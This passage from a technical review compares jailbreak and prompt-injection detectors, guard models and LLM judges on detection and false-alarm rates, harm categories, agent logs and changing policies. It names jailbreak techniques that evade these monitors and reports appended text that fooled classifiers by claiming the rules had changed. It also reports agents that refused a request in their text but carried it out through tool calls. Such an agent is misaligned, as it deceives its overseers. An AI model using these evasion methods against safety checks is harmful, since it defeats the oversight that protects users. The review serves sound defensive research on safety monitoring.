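The dedicated detectors had a median false positive rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the generalists. But there are only five dedicated detectors, two of which are different sizes of Prompt Guard 2, so the median is just LLM Guard's result.

Lakera Guard is the only dedicated detector that Waibl and colleagues tested on plain requests as well as disguised ones, so it can be compared with GPT-5.2 on all four combinations of harm and disguise. The two detect almost the same share of plain harmful requests, and Lakera Guard detects slightly more of the disguised harmful ones. But Lakera Guard also flags far more harmless requests, 20.3% of the plain ones and 81.9% of the disguised ones, compared with 0.3% and 15.9% for GPT-5.2.

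The results for each technique in Waibl and colleagues' own dataset show more clearly what the detectors react to. These are medians:

| Technique | Dedicated: detection | Dedicated: FPR | Generalist: detection | Generalist: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 54.7% | 43.0% | 91.4% | 2.1% |
| Low-resource language | 16.6% | 8.1% | 80.2% | 0.0% |
| Structured formats | 89.4% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 43.5% |
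| ASCII art | 43.1% | 44.0% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| Altered words | 38.4% | 51.0% | 91.0% | 0.5% |
| Nonsense suffix | 10.3% | 4.0% | 90.8% | 0.0% |
| Role-play and psychological framing | 70.5% | 70.0% | 85.9% | 16.8% |
| Few-shot | 5.6% | 1.0% | 91.7% | 0.5% |
| Distraction | 6.5% | 5.0% | 89.4% | 1.0% |

For most jailbreak techniques, the dedicated detectors flag harmless requests nearly as often as harmful ones. PIGuard flagged every prompt in a structured format, harmful or not, as well as 91% of the harmful role-plays and 94% of the harmless ones. The fix that reduced PIGuard's false alarms on single trigger words evidently doesn't work for whole jailbreak templates.

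LLM Guard flagged 36% of the harmless prompts in low-resource languages. False alarms would be hardest to justify in these languages, because the harmless prompts look just like ordinary speakers' questions.

The best generalists detected most of the disguised harmful prompts. GPT-5.2 caught between 89% and 97% of them under every technique except ASCII art, where it caught 12%. Most systems struggled with ASCII art, and 17 of the 19 detected less than half of the harmful prompts written in it. The two exceptions, PIGuard and LLM Guard, also flagged at least 88% of the harmless ASCII art.

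Generalists also react to wording, though less than specialists do. Their median FPR on structured formats is 43.5%, perhaps because some of those wrappers contain explicit instructions to drop safety training, which a judge could reasonably treat as an attack. On the BET prompts, their median FPR rose from 2.8% with one technique to 23.2% with three or more, but the size of that rise is uncertain because every harmless BET prompt contains the same sentence.

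Some of Claude's false alarms came from a separate Anthropic filter that can stop a request, not from the model's own verdict. Without those stops, the FPR of Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%. A false alarm from either source would block the user, but the higher figure would mislead an operator who wanted only the model's judgment.

### Newer and larger generalists

Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related generalists and found that the newer or larger model had a lower FPR on disguised prompts in five of them. In three of those five, it also detected fewer attacks. For example, GPT-5.4's FPR was 3.4 points lower than GPT-5.2's, and its detection rate was 4.1 points lower. A model that had only become less likely to flag any prompt would show the same pattern, so the lower FPR doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

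The two Claude Sonnet models provide better evidence of progress. Version 4.6 has a much lower FPR than version 4.5 (14.4% against 25.6%) and a slightly higher detection rate (77.7% against 76.6%). Gpt-oss is the exception among the six pairs. Its larger version detects more attacks than the smaller one (88.2% against 67.3%) but also flags more harmless prompts. An operator therefore can't assume that an upgraded judge will catch more jailbreaks.

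### What the comparison leaves out

Waibl and colleagues ran each specialist only on its main task, so Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and the other guard models that did well on plain requests were never tested on the disguised ones. The dedicated detectors were specially trained to look for attacks, while the generalists were asked about harm. A difference in their results could therefore come from either the training or the question. Guard models are specially trained and look for harm, so testing them on disguised requests would help to separate the two explanations.

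The jailbreak results also come from a single run at the providers' default settings. Waibl and colleagues assume that repeated runs would vary as little as they did on plain requests, but they note that disguised prompts lie closer to the dividing line and might vary more. Extra variation could change the ranking of classifiers with similar scores, but it is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two median FPRs.

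The generalists' advantage also comes with longer run times. On these tests, the median generalist took 37 times as long as the median dedicated detector. Prompt Guard 2 needs about 0.03 seconds per prompt, and GPT-5.2 needs about 1.25 seconds.

### Prompt injection reverses the result

On two public sets of prompt injections, the best dedicated detectors are clearly ahead:

| Classifier | Detection, both sets | FPR, both sets | Detection, deepset | Detection, Malignant |
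|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 85.2% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 2.6% | 44.5% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.3% | 2.4% | 36.5% | 96.0% |

Only two of the dedicated detectors did better than the leading generalists, none of which detected more than 69.2% overall. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard 2 did no better than those generalists.

Nearly all of the gap between PIGuard and the generalists comes from one dataset, deepset, which mixes English and German and often contains injections that would do little harm. The generalists were again asked whether the prompt was harmful. A hidden order to answer every question in rhyme is an injection, but a generalist can correctly call it harmless, and the benchmark counts that as a miss. On Malignant, the best generalists come within a few points of PIGuard.

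The labels largely explain why the ranking flips. A prompt's label in the jailbreak sets depends on harm, which is what the generalists were asked about, while its label in the injection sets depends on whether it is an attack, which is what PIGuard was trained to detect. Waibl and colleagues accept that an instruction written for injections might narrow the gap. Li and Liu's own tests also suggest this, since PIGuard, then called InjecGuard, caught slightly fewer attacks than GPT-4o.

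### Guard models on jailbreaks

The survey by Wang and colleagues fills part of the gap, because it includes specialists trained to recognise harm. They ran 13 configurations of jailbreak defences against nine attacks on a Llama 3 model. These are the detection rates for some of the defences that check the user's prompt:

| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | SelfDefend |
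|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the web | 100% | 44% | 97% | 99% | 72% |
| Suffixes optimised by an algorithm | 92% | 61% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Mutated human templates | 100% | 32% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Prompts by an attacking model | 6% | 54% | 94% | 93% | 82% |
| Requests split into parts | 6% | 16% | 50% | 64% | 87% |
| Translation into Bengali | 0% | 5% | 20% | 65% | 42% |
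| Attack over several messages | 0% | 3% | 24% | 26% | 23% |
| The same, adapting to replies | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Prompt Guard detected every jailbreak collected from the web and every mutation of a human-written template, but almost none of the prompts generated by an attacking model. This is the result to expect if the detector has learned a set of templates.

WildGuard and GuardReasoner did far better on those composed prompts, and they caught at least 93% in each of the first four rows. So special training doesn't prevent a classifier from recognising disguised requests, at least in English and within one message. What it was trained to look for seems to matter more. But training a classifier to look for harm isn't enough, because the original Llama Guard was also trained on harm and did poorly throughout.

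SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to check the request, comes closest to a generalist judge. The version in the table first works out the intention behind the request. It did best on requests split into parts, where the intention is hard to see from the wording, but it trailed WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the first four rows. It used about as much memory as a filter built on a 7-billion-parameter model, so its results are weak evidence of how a judge like GPT-5.2 would compare.

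Some of WildGuard's lead may come from flagging prompts more readily. On a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, it raised more false alarms than GuardReasoner or this version of SelfDefend. The survey's harmless prompts are all plainly worded, so the survey doesn't test whether WildGuard would allow a harmless question framed as a role-play. Three of the attacks also generate new prompts during the test, so the defences didn't all face the same prompts.

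Fomin compared four kinds of classifier by attack type. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B with a simple instruction, and the probe was the one for the same model from the leave-one-dataset-out tests. With its threshold at 0.9, the probe had about the same FPR as the judge and Llama Guard:

| Attack type | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Prompted Llama | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
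| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Injections in emails and other data | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Injections in tool results | – | – | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Mixed datasets | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% | 74.9% |
| FPR, harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

On jailbreaks, the probe does only as well as a judge, which is the same Llama model asked for a verdict. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, emphasises the probe's 30.6-point lead over Llama Guard on jailbreaks. The probe's advantage over the judge is on injections, and a better instruction for the judge reduces it. With three examples in its instruction, the judge caught 46.0% of injections in a smaller test at an FPR of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at about the same FPR.

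Llama Guard caught nearly all the plain harmful requests but missed most of the jailbreaks, so disguising a harmful request can hide the harm from some guard models. Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 have no scores for tool results because neither can take descriptions of an agent's tools as input.

Prompt Guard 2 has an FPR of 0.4% on Fomin's benchmark and 31% in BELLS-O. The rate is lower on Fomin's benchmark because its harmless prompts are ordinary emails, questions and instructions, and hardly any use jailbreak wording. Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction may have a similar cause. Every prompt in that dataset comes with the same system message about a secret password, and the benchmark has no harmless conversations with that message, so a detector could reach 100% by reacting to the message alone.

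### How new the attacks were

Some of these scores may be inflated because the test prompts were in the detectors' training data. In BELLS-O, the dedicated detectors have a higher median detection rate than the generalists on only one of the four jailbreak datasets, In-the-Wild (about 92% versus 73%). That collection has been public since 2023. Prompt Guard 2 detected 93% of its prompts but only about 18% of the harmful prompts in Waibl and colleagues' own dataset. The first Prompt Guard's perfect score in the survey was also on prompts from In-the-Wild.

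Training on the test prompts would produce this pattern, but so would training on similar ones. In-the-Wild also has no verified harmless prompts, so a detector can flag every disguised prompt there without lowering its score. It is unclear whether the developers of Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard or Lakera Guard trained on this collection or the two public injection sets, so PIGuard's lead on injections is less certain than its scores suggest.

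Waibl and colleagues wrote or generated the prompts in their dataset, so the training data is unlikely to contain copies. But researchers had published most of the jailbreak techniques years earlier, and any developer could have trained on examples. The generalists' good results therefore show that they can detect known techniques in new prompts, but not how well a judge would handle a technique that was unpublished when its training ended.

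Fomin came closest to testing that by withholding whole categories of attack from the probe's training. Accuracy on jailbreaks fell from 70.8% with one dataset withheld to 69.8% with the whole category withheld. For injections hidden in emails, tool results and other data, it fell from 62.3% to 61.6%. However, two of the mixed datasets that stayed in training also contain jailbreaks, so the probe had still seen the kind of attack that Fomin meant to withhold. The small drop in jailbreak accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe can detect jailbreaks, even at this modest rate, without training on any.

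## New harm categories, professional domains and input formats

A specialist classifier can miss harm even when no jailbreak disguises it. Its taxonomy may lack the category, as Llama Guard's lacks copyright. Even if the taxonomy includes the category, the request may use the vocabulary of an unfamiliar field, as when an accountant describes fraud. The harm may also appear in an unfamiliar format, such as a command in the log of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools). Researchers have seldom tested a generalist judge on the same items as the specialists, so there is little evidence about which kind handles these cases better.

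### What a missing category does to the training data

Training data usually labels harmful requests outside a fixed taxonomy as safe, so the classifier learns to allow them. If the data contains no such requests, the classifier's verdict depends on which training examples they resemble. For example, a request for a pirated book resembles an ordinary request for a book, so the classifier may allow it.

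Developers can also train a model to recognize harms missing from its category list. Llama Guard's developers trained it to answer "safe" when they had deleted the violated category from the list. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, also deleted categories, but trained their model to report that the content is unsafe and fits no listed category, and to suggest a name for the missing one. They report a 52.6% improvement in detecting such cases. ProGuard's approach can catch harms that nobody listed, but it may also flag content that an operator meant to permit by removing its category, which Llama Guard's rule allows.

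Suppose an operator adds the category "reproducing copyrighted text", and a user asks for the whole first chapter of a novel published last spring. Each kind of classifier needs something different before it can recognise the request:

| Classifier | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Small text encoder | Labelled examples and retraining. The examples should include near misses, such as a request for a summary of the chapter, or the classifier may learn to flag the word "chapter". |
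| Guard model with a fixed taxonomy | The same examples and further training, mixed with older data so that it doesn't get worse at the other categories. |
| Activation probe | The same examples, but only the small classifier has to be refitted. |
| Guard model that reads its taxonomy | A new entry with a definition, and probably some examples if its training data treated such requests as safe. |
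| Policy-conditioned classifier | A written rule that also covers what is allowed, such as short quotations. |
| Generalist judge | The same rule in its instruction. A judge asked only whether the request is harmful could reasonably answer no. |

A written rule doesn't give the classifier the facts needed to apply it. Applying this one also requires knowing that the novel is recent and that a chapter of Jane Austen would be free to copy. The operator needs labelled examples in every case, if only to check that the new rule works.

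### Tests that leave out a category

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained a small guard on WildGuard's data without four of the risk topics, then tested it on those topics. The guard did about as well on three of them as it did after training on the full data, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright, fell to 62.2%. The paper concludes that the guard has learned general signs of unsafe behaviour. The copyright result suggests that those signs help mainly when a new harm resembles those in the training data.

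Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *POLICYMEM*, left out whole taxonomies. Their guard converts the description of each policy into a set of directions in a numerical space, and converts each request and reply into a single point z in the same space. The score they used for this test is

score = max over p of ‖Uₚᵀz‖²

where Uₚ holds the directions for policy p and z has length 1. The score is 1 if z lies entirely within the directions of some policy, and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. With five safety datasets, Bei and colleagues trained on four, removed the fifth taxonomy's policies and tested on the fifth dataset. The average AUC was 0.930, compared with 0.958 when all five were in training.

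That loss is small, but the test is easier than it sounds. Most safety taxonomies cover violence and hate under some name, so removing one taxonomy doesn't remove those harms from training. AUC also doesn't show whether the old threshold would still work.

In another experiment, Bei and colleagues gave the guard descriptions of 20 new policies from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, but no labelled examples. Detection reached 92% of the level it reached after joint training. The guard was much worse at identifying which policy a reply had violated, and needed 50 examples per policy to reach 93% of the jointly trained level. Descriptions may therefore be enough for an operator who only wants to block harmful replies, but one who sends different violations to different teams will probably need labelled examples.

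Neither experiment compares the held-out guard with a generalist judge. Bei and colleagues tested a generalist judge, Qwen2.5-72B, on the ordinary test sets. Its average F1 on unsafe replies was 0.81, compared with 0.86 for WildGuard and 0.88 for their own guard trained on all five datasets.

### Professional domains

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, tested 19 systems on material from eight domains. The benchmark is also called Poly-Guard but is unrelated to the PolyGuard models. Kang and colleagues extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, including company codes of conduct, bar association guidance and the EU AI Act. An uncensored language model then wrote examples that break each rule, and a further instruction turned these into harmless examples on the same topic.

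The only generalist is GPT-4o, the model behind an entry called LLM Guard, which behaves quite unlike the attack detector of that name in BELLS. Each cell below gives F1 and then the detection rate, in per cent, averaged over subdomains where a domain has several:

| Domain | Granite Guardian 3B | MD-Judge 2 | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o (generalist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 71 / 84 | 75 / 77 | 75 / 87 | 64 / 58 | 77 / 81 |
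| General regulation | 73 / 84 | 73 / 78 | 62 / 81 | 6 / 4 | 63 / 66 |
| Human resources | 79 / 88 | 78 / 68 | 74 / 70 | 38 / 26 | 70 / 59 |
| Finance | 90 / 86 | 77 / 63 | 87 / 77 | 59 / 61 | 86 / 76 |
| Law | 80 / 74 | 66 / 50 | 76 / 64 | 57 / 66 | 71 / 56 |
| Education | 80 / 84 | 78 / 68 | 69 / 65 | 34 / 23 | 63 / 52 |
| Code generation | 64 / 55 | 57 / 45 | 55 / 50 | 39 / 29 | 49 / 33 |
| Cybersecurity | 85 / 90 | 89 / 90 | 80 / 86 | 84 / 76 | 84 / 90 |

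Kang and colleagues conclude that each system specialises in certain domains. Granite Guardian does best on formal material such as finance and human resources, which they attribute to its training, and GPT-4o leads on social media. Llama Guard 4 is the clearest example, catching 76% of the harmful cybersecurity items but only 4% of those based on general regulation. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, which isn't in the table, catches none of the harmful finance items.

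Some of the variation comes from the domains themselves, though. Almost every system in the table does well on cybersecurity and badly on code. About half of the items are harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 67, and none of the 19 systems reached that on code.

The same arithmetic also undermines the paper's conclusion that a smaller guard can be better than a larger one. Llama Guard 3 1B has an average F1 of 0.485, compared with 0.423 for the 8B version. But the 1B model's scores on social media messages imply that it flagged about 44% of the harmful messages and 45% of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing.

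GPT-4o ranks fifth of the 19 when all eight domains are weighted equally, with an average F1 of 70 against 78 for Granite Guardian 3B. So a capable general model isn't necessarily better than a small specialist in unfamiliar domains, although GPT-4o is only one generalist and is now an old model.

A good score in a domain is also weak evidence that a classifier will withstand attacks there. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five leading systems had all flagged and appended text optimised to change the verdict. One tactic was to falsely tell the classifier that the risk categories had changed. On average, the attacks reversed 20% of WildGuard's verdicts, 65% of GPT-4o's and 93% of Granite Guardian 5B's.

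Choi and colleagues tried to close the domain gap with training. They collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. Harmless prompts came from Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. Their guard, ExpGuard, trained on 56,653 items, of which 19,907 came from the three domains. They compared it with 15 existing classifiers, none of them a prompted generalist. These are F1 scores:

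| Classifier | Finance prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All prompts | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard without domain data | – | – | – | 85.3 | 92.0 |
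| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

For prompts, domain training explains nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard, because without that training ExpGuard scores only 0.9 points higher than WildGuard. For replies, domain training adds only 0.7 points, so most of ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard must come from something else, perhaps from training on replies written by the same models that wrote the test replies. Aegis Guard does better than WildGuard on replies, trailing ExpGuard by 5.5 points.

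The prompt result may also be somewhat inflated, because the same process produced the training and test prompts. A bank's customers would probably word a fraudulent request differently than GPT-4o does when given a Wikipedia abstract.

Choi and colleagues did not test any generalists, but they used three to label the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each reasoned about an item and chose a category, and at least two had to agree. Bank employees then checked the finance items in the test set, and their labels matched the models' with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies. This suggests that generalists can recognise harm in financial jargon, but the employees saw the models' label before choosing their own, and the researchers had already discarded items on which no two models agreed. Experts did not check the medical and legal items.

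### New input formats

An input's format can change while the harm and the rules stay the same. An instruction to leak customer records may arrive as a chat message or as one of 30 commands in an agent's log. Checking only what the agent writes to its user isn't enough. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found 219 cases across six models in which the agent refused a request in its text but carried it out through tool calls, even though its instructions stressed safety.

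Extra context can also help. On code and cybersecurity, Kang and colleagues found that nearly all the systems they compared had a higher F1 on conversations than on single statements or instructions. But most guards were trained on conversations, and few on agent logs or on the reasoning that some models write before they answer. On such reasoning, the original Llama Guard had an F1 of about 24 in *TRACE* (2026), while the best guard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had an F1 of 84.

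Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, provide the most useful comparison, because they ran specialists and two generalists on the same benchmarks. ATBench consists of complete agent logs. PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with a policy, and DynaBench pairs other interactions with a policy. The scores are F1:

| Classifier | Trained mainly for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
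| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and replies | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Prompts and replies | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | User-written policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Generalist | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
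| GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Qwen3Guard, one of the best guards on plain requests, almost completely fails on agent logs. GPT-5.2 has the highest average, at 75, and no bad result. AgentDoG, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard each do best relative to the other specialists on a benchmark whose team overlaps with their own, so their leads may not carry over to an operator's logs. F1 alone also hides false alarms. If half of ATBench's logs were unsafe, flagging every log would give an F1 of 67, about the same as GPT-5.2's score there.

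Pham and colleagues built UniGuard by having a language model rewrite 1,000 safety cases as conversations, single-agent logs and logs of several agents working together. They trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B on all the versions, with an added objective that makes the model's internal representations of versions of the same case more similar. Its average F1 on the three benchmarks rose by 45 points, and its scores on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed.

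Most of that gain seems to come from the training data, since a version trained on the same data with only the usual classification objective gained 32 points. The training data included synthetic agent logs, so ATBench tests the guard on a new style of log rather than a new format. Pham and colleagues make this distinction and don't claim that UniGuard can handle new domains, tools or kinds of violation.

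Adding training examples that came with written policies raised F1 from 64.78 to 70.26 on PolicyGuardBench, but by only 0.14 points on ATBench and 0.39 on DynaBench. The policies came from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, so the guard may have learned the kind of rule that benchmark uses without getting much better at applying rules in general.

A new format can also distort a classifier's confidence scores. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold on development data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a reviewer. On the three benchmarks, the guard decided only 34–42% of cases when trained without an objective that penalises misplaced confidence, and 73–78% when trained with one.

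Even within agent logs, training a classifier to judge complete logs may not help it judge single steps. AgentDoG learned to judge complete logs, but an operator who wants to stop a harmful action has to judge each step before the agent takes it. *StepGuard* (2026) compares a version of AgentDoG with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the general model it was trained from. The AgentDoG version had a higher average F1 than Qwen3-4B-Instruct on complete logs but a lower one on single steps.

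## Following a policy that has changed

When an operator edits its policy, the correct labels for some texts change, and only a classifier that takes the policy as input along with the text can adjust. Specialists trained on many different policies apply unfamiliar rules about as well as good general models do, and much better than guards trained on one fixed policy. But both specialists and general models often keep enforcing a rule the operator has deleted.

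### One deleted rule

A fixed classifier computes a function of the content alone, f(x). A policy-conditioned classifier computes f(x, P), where P is the list of rules. The correct label is

y(x, P) = 1 if x breaks at least one rule in P, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a furniture shop gives its chatbot three rules: (1) don't offer discounts, (2) don't give medical advice, and (3) don't name competitors. The shop later decides to allow discounts and deletes rule 1.

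| Chatbot's reply | Label under all three rules | Label after rule 1 is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "I can take 10% off if you order today." | Violation | Allowed |
| "I can take 10% off, and this chair will cure your back pain." | Violation | Violation (rule 2) |
| "Yes, we deliver on Saturdays." | Allowed | Allowed |

A fixed classifier trained under the three rules will flag the first two replies before and after the change. If the shop raises the threshold until the first reply passes, the second may pass too.

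A classifier whose output depends only on the content gives the first reply the same label under both policies, so it is right under one and wrong under the other. On a test set where every reply is judged under both policies and the correct label changes each time, its accuracy is exactly 50%. A better classifier of the same type could in principle label new jailbreaks and new sources of text perfectly, but it could not be right under both policies. Developers can retrain it for the new rules, but it will then mislabel these replies for any customer who still uses the old ones.

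A policy-conditioned classifier can get both halves right, but it may not use the rules in its input. If discounts broke the rules in most of its training examples, it may flag the first reply whatever the list contains, which is the same kind of shortcut as reacting to a trigger word. Deleting rule 3 is a second check, because the deletion should not change any of the three labels.

### Training a classifier to use the rules

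Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 rules by hand to train DynaGuard, used general models to help expand them to 5,000, and combined and paraphrased these into 40,000 policies. Many of the rules have little to do with safety in the usual sense, such as one that allows returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days. General models then wrote a conversation for each policy, and GPT-4o labelled the conversation by checking one rule at a time, which general models do more reliably than checking a long list. DynaGuard has to learn the harder task of checking the whole list together.

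For rules r, a conversation x and a correct label y, the basic training loss is

−log P(y | r, x)

The model is given the rules and the conversation, and the loss is large when it assigns the correct label a low probability. In a third of the examples, the model also learns to write out its reasoning before the label. Hoover and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 of their own conversations and 40,000 examples from ordinary safety datasets, converted to the same format. They then added a round of reinforcement learning.

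Hoover and colleagues' test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations. The policies have a median of 10 rules and a maximum of 91, and none of the rules appears in the training data. DynaGuard-8B scored an F1 of 73.1, compared with 60.7 for Qwen3-8B, the general model it was trained from, and 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini. WildGuard scored 20.9. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, even though the researchers gave it a custom category for breaches of the supplied rules.

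OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a written policy. Neither of the earlier comparisons that included it used texts whose correct label changed with the policy, so they don't show whether the model would follow an edited rule.

Developers can also vary the harm taxonomy during training. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 19 taxonomies with 167 policies in total and gave their model varying selections of categories. But they always included the violated category, so the model saw no training examples in which a verdict changed to "safe" because a rule was missing.

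SingGuard, a guard for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group, was trained on edited rules. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) widened or narrowed a rule, added an exemption, or changed the evidence it required, and then relabelled the same content. A photograph of a gun might become acceptable once the rule exempts museum displays, and a harmless sports video might become a violation under a new rule. The training data covers all four combinations of safe and unsafe before and after the edit.

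SingGuard also varied how the rules appeared. The model sometimes received the full taxonomy, sometimes a single relevant or irrelevant rule, and sometimes several rules merged or reworded. This makes it harder for the model to rely on a rule's title or position in the list.

### Removing only the violated rule

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether models adjust their verdicts when a rule is deleted. They took items that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rules, so that the correct verdict became "safe". On another dataset, they reordered the rules, which shouldn't change any verdict.

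| Model | F1, full policy | Changed to "safe" after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Verdicts unchanged by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 55.1 | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6 | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. In their deletion test, DynaGuard-8B failed to change its verdict in nearly two thirds of cases, which should worry anyone who plans to delete a rule. But "eroded" implies that the model was better before fine-tuning, and the test didn't include Qwen3-8B, from which DynaGuard-8B was made. It used Qwen3-4B, which is half the size. DynaGuard was also the only specialist in the test. Li and colleagues left out LPG, the rival guard they were presenting.

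The deletion test may also favour models that call most things safe. When Li and colleagues withheld the whole policy, all three models defaulted to "safe", which brought their F1 below 6. Li and colleagues also made a harder version of DynaBench by shuffling half of the rule lists and deleting the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe items. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.5% on this version, but Qwen3-4B's rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, presumably because deleting the rules made some of its wrong "safe" answers correct.

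The deletion test percentages also seem to be based on very different numbers of items. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that Qwen3-4B flagged at most 30% of the violations, so it can't have changed its verdict on 64% of them. The 64% is probably a share of the violations it had flagged. If so, DynaGuard-8B got both verdicts right on about one and a half times as many items as Qwen3-4B, because it had flagged far more violations. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B got both right on more than two and a half times as many as DynaGuard-8B. On this count, reasoning still has an advantage, but plain Qwen3-4B no longer leads the specialist.

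Reordering also produced mixed results. DynaGuard lost 7.4 points of accuracy, the most of any model tested, but it still finished slightly above plain Qwen3-4B, and fewer of its verdicts changed. GuardReasoner-3B, another specialist, gained 6.4 points from the same reordering. Changes in accuracy therefore depend partly on whether the original order suited the model.

Comparisons of the same model before and after training count against general erosion. Hoover and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's F1 on DynaBench's unfamiliar rules from 26.7 to 75.4 by training it on their conversations and reasoning examples. Training on ordinary safety data raised it only to 33.3. Li and colleagues themselves report that DynaGuard-4B had an F1 of 77.0 on PolicyGuardBench, a set of agent logs it wasn't trained on, compared with 53.5 for Qwen3-4B. (Pham and colleagues measured only 59.3 for a DynaGuard model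 on that benchmark, so the size of the gain is uncertain.)

Training clearly improved DynaGuard's ability to find violations of new rules, but it may not have taught the model to notice when a rule is missing. Hoover and colleagues generated a conversation for each policy, so the model had little practice judging the same conversation under two different policies.

### Relaxed rules and new restrictions

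The dynamic-rule test in *SingGuard* covers changes in both directions. It has 500 items for each combination of labels before and after the edit. These are accuracies:

| Model | Stays unsafe | Stays safe | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 52.4% | 94.4% | 73.8% | 38.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning (general) | 64.8% | 93.2% | 73.6% | 51.8% | 70.9% |
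| SingGuard, without reasoning | 76.4% | 89.2% | 68.0% | 54.2% | 72.0% |
| SingGuard, with reasoning | 75.8% | 91.6% | 72.2% | 57.0% | 74.2% |

SingGuard's verdicts depended much more on the active rules than Qwen3-VL-8B's did. Among items that were originally unsafe, Qwen3-VL-8B passed 73.8% when no active rule covered them and 47.6% when one did, a difference of 26 points. For SingGuard with reasoning, the figures were 72.2% and 24.2%, a difference of 48 points. The general models did slightly better than SingGuard when an edit made unsafe content acceptable, which is the column closest to Li and colleagues' deletion test. Read alone, that column would give the wrong impression that special training had made SingGuard worse at following rules.

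Even SingGuard missed 43% of the items that a new rule made unsafe. It may also have had an advantage, because the same team designed the test and the training data around the same four combinations. Policy training seems to matter more than being a specialist, since GuardReasoner-VL, a specialist without policy training, averaged 61.2%, below the general Qwen3-VL-8B.

### The same image under several policies

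Images make policy changes easy to test because a researcher can keep the image the same and change only the rules. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity that a family policy blocks. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PolicyShiftBench, which tests each of 265 images under about eight combinations of policies. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting. The team then wrote each policy as a set of rules about those facts, so a program could work out the correct label under any policy.

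Their paired score uses images whose correct label differs between policies. It counts a pair only if the model is right under both, so a fixed classifier always scores zero. These are the results on 12 policies held out of the training of Song and colleagues' own guard:

| Model | Kind | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Specialist, trained on varied policies | 67.0 | 70.4 |
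| GPT-5.4 | General | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | Other specialist | 54.7 | 2.2 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | Specialist, trained on varied policies | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 27.0 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Other specialist | 9.9 | 1.1 |

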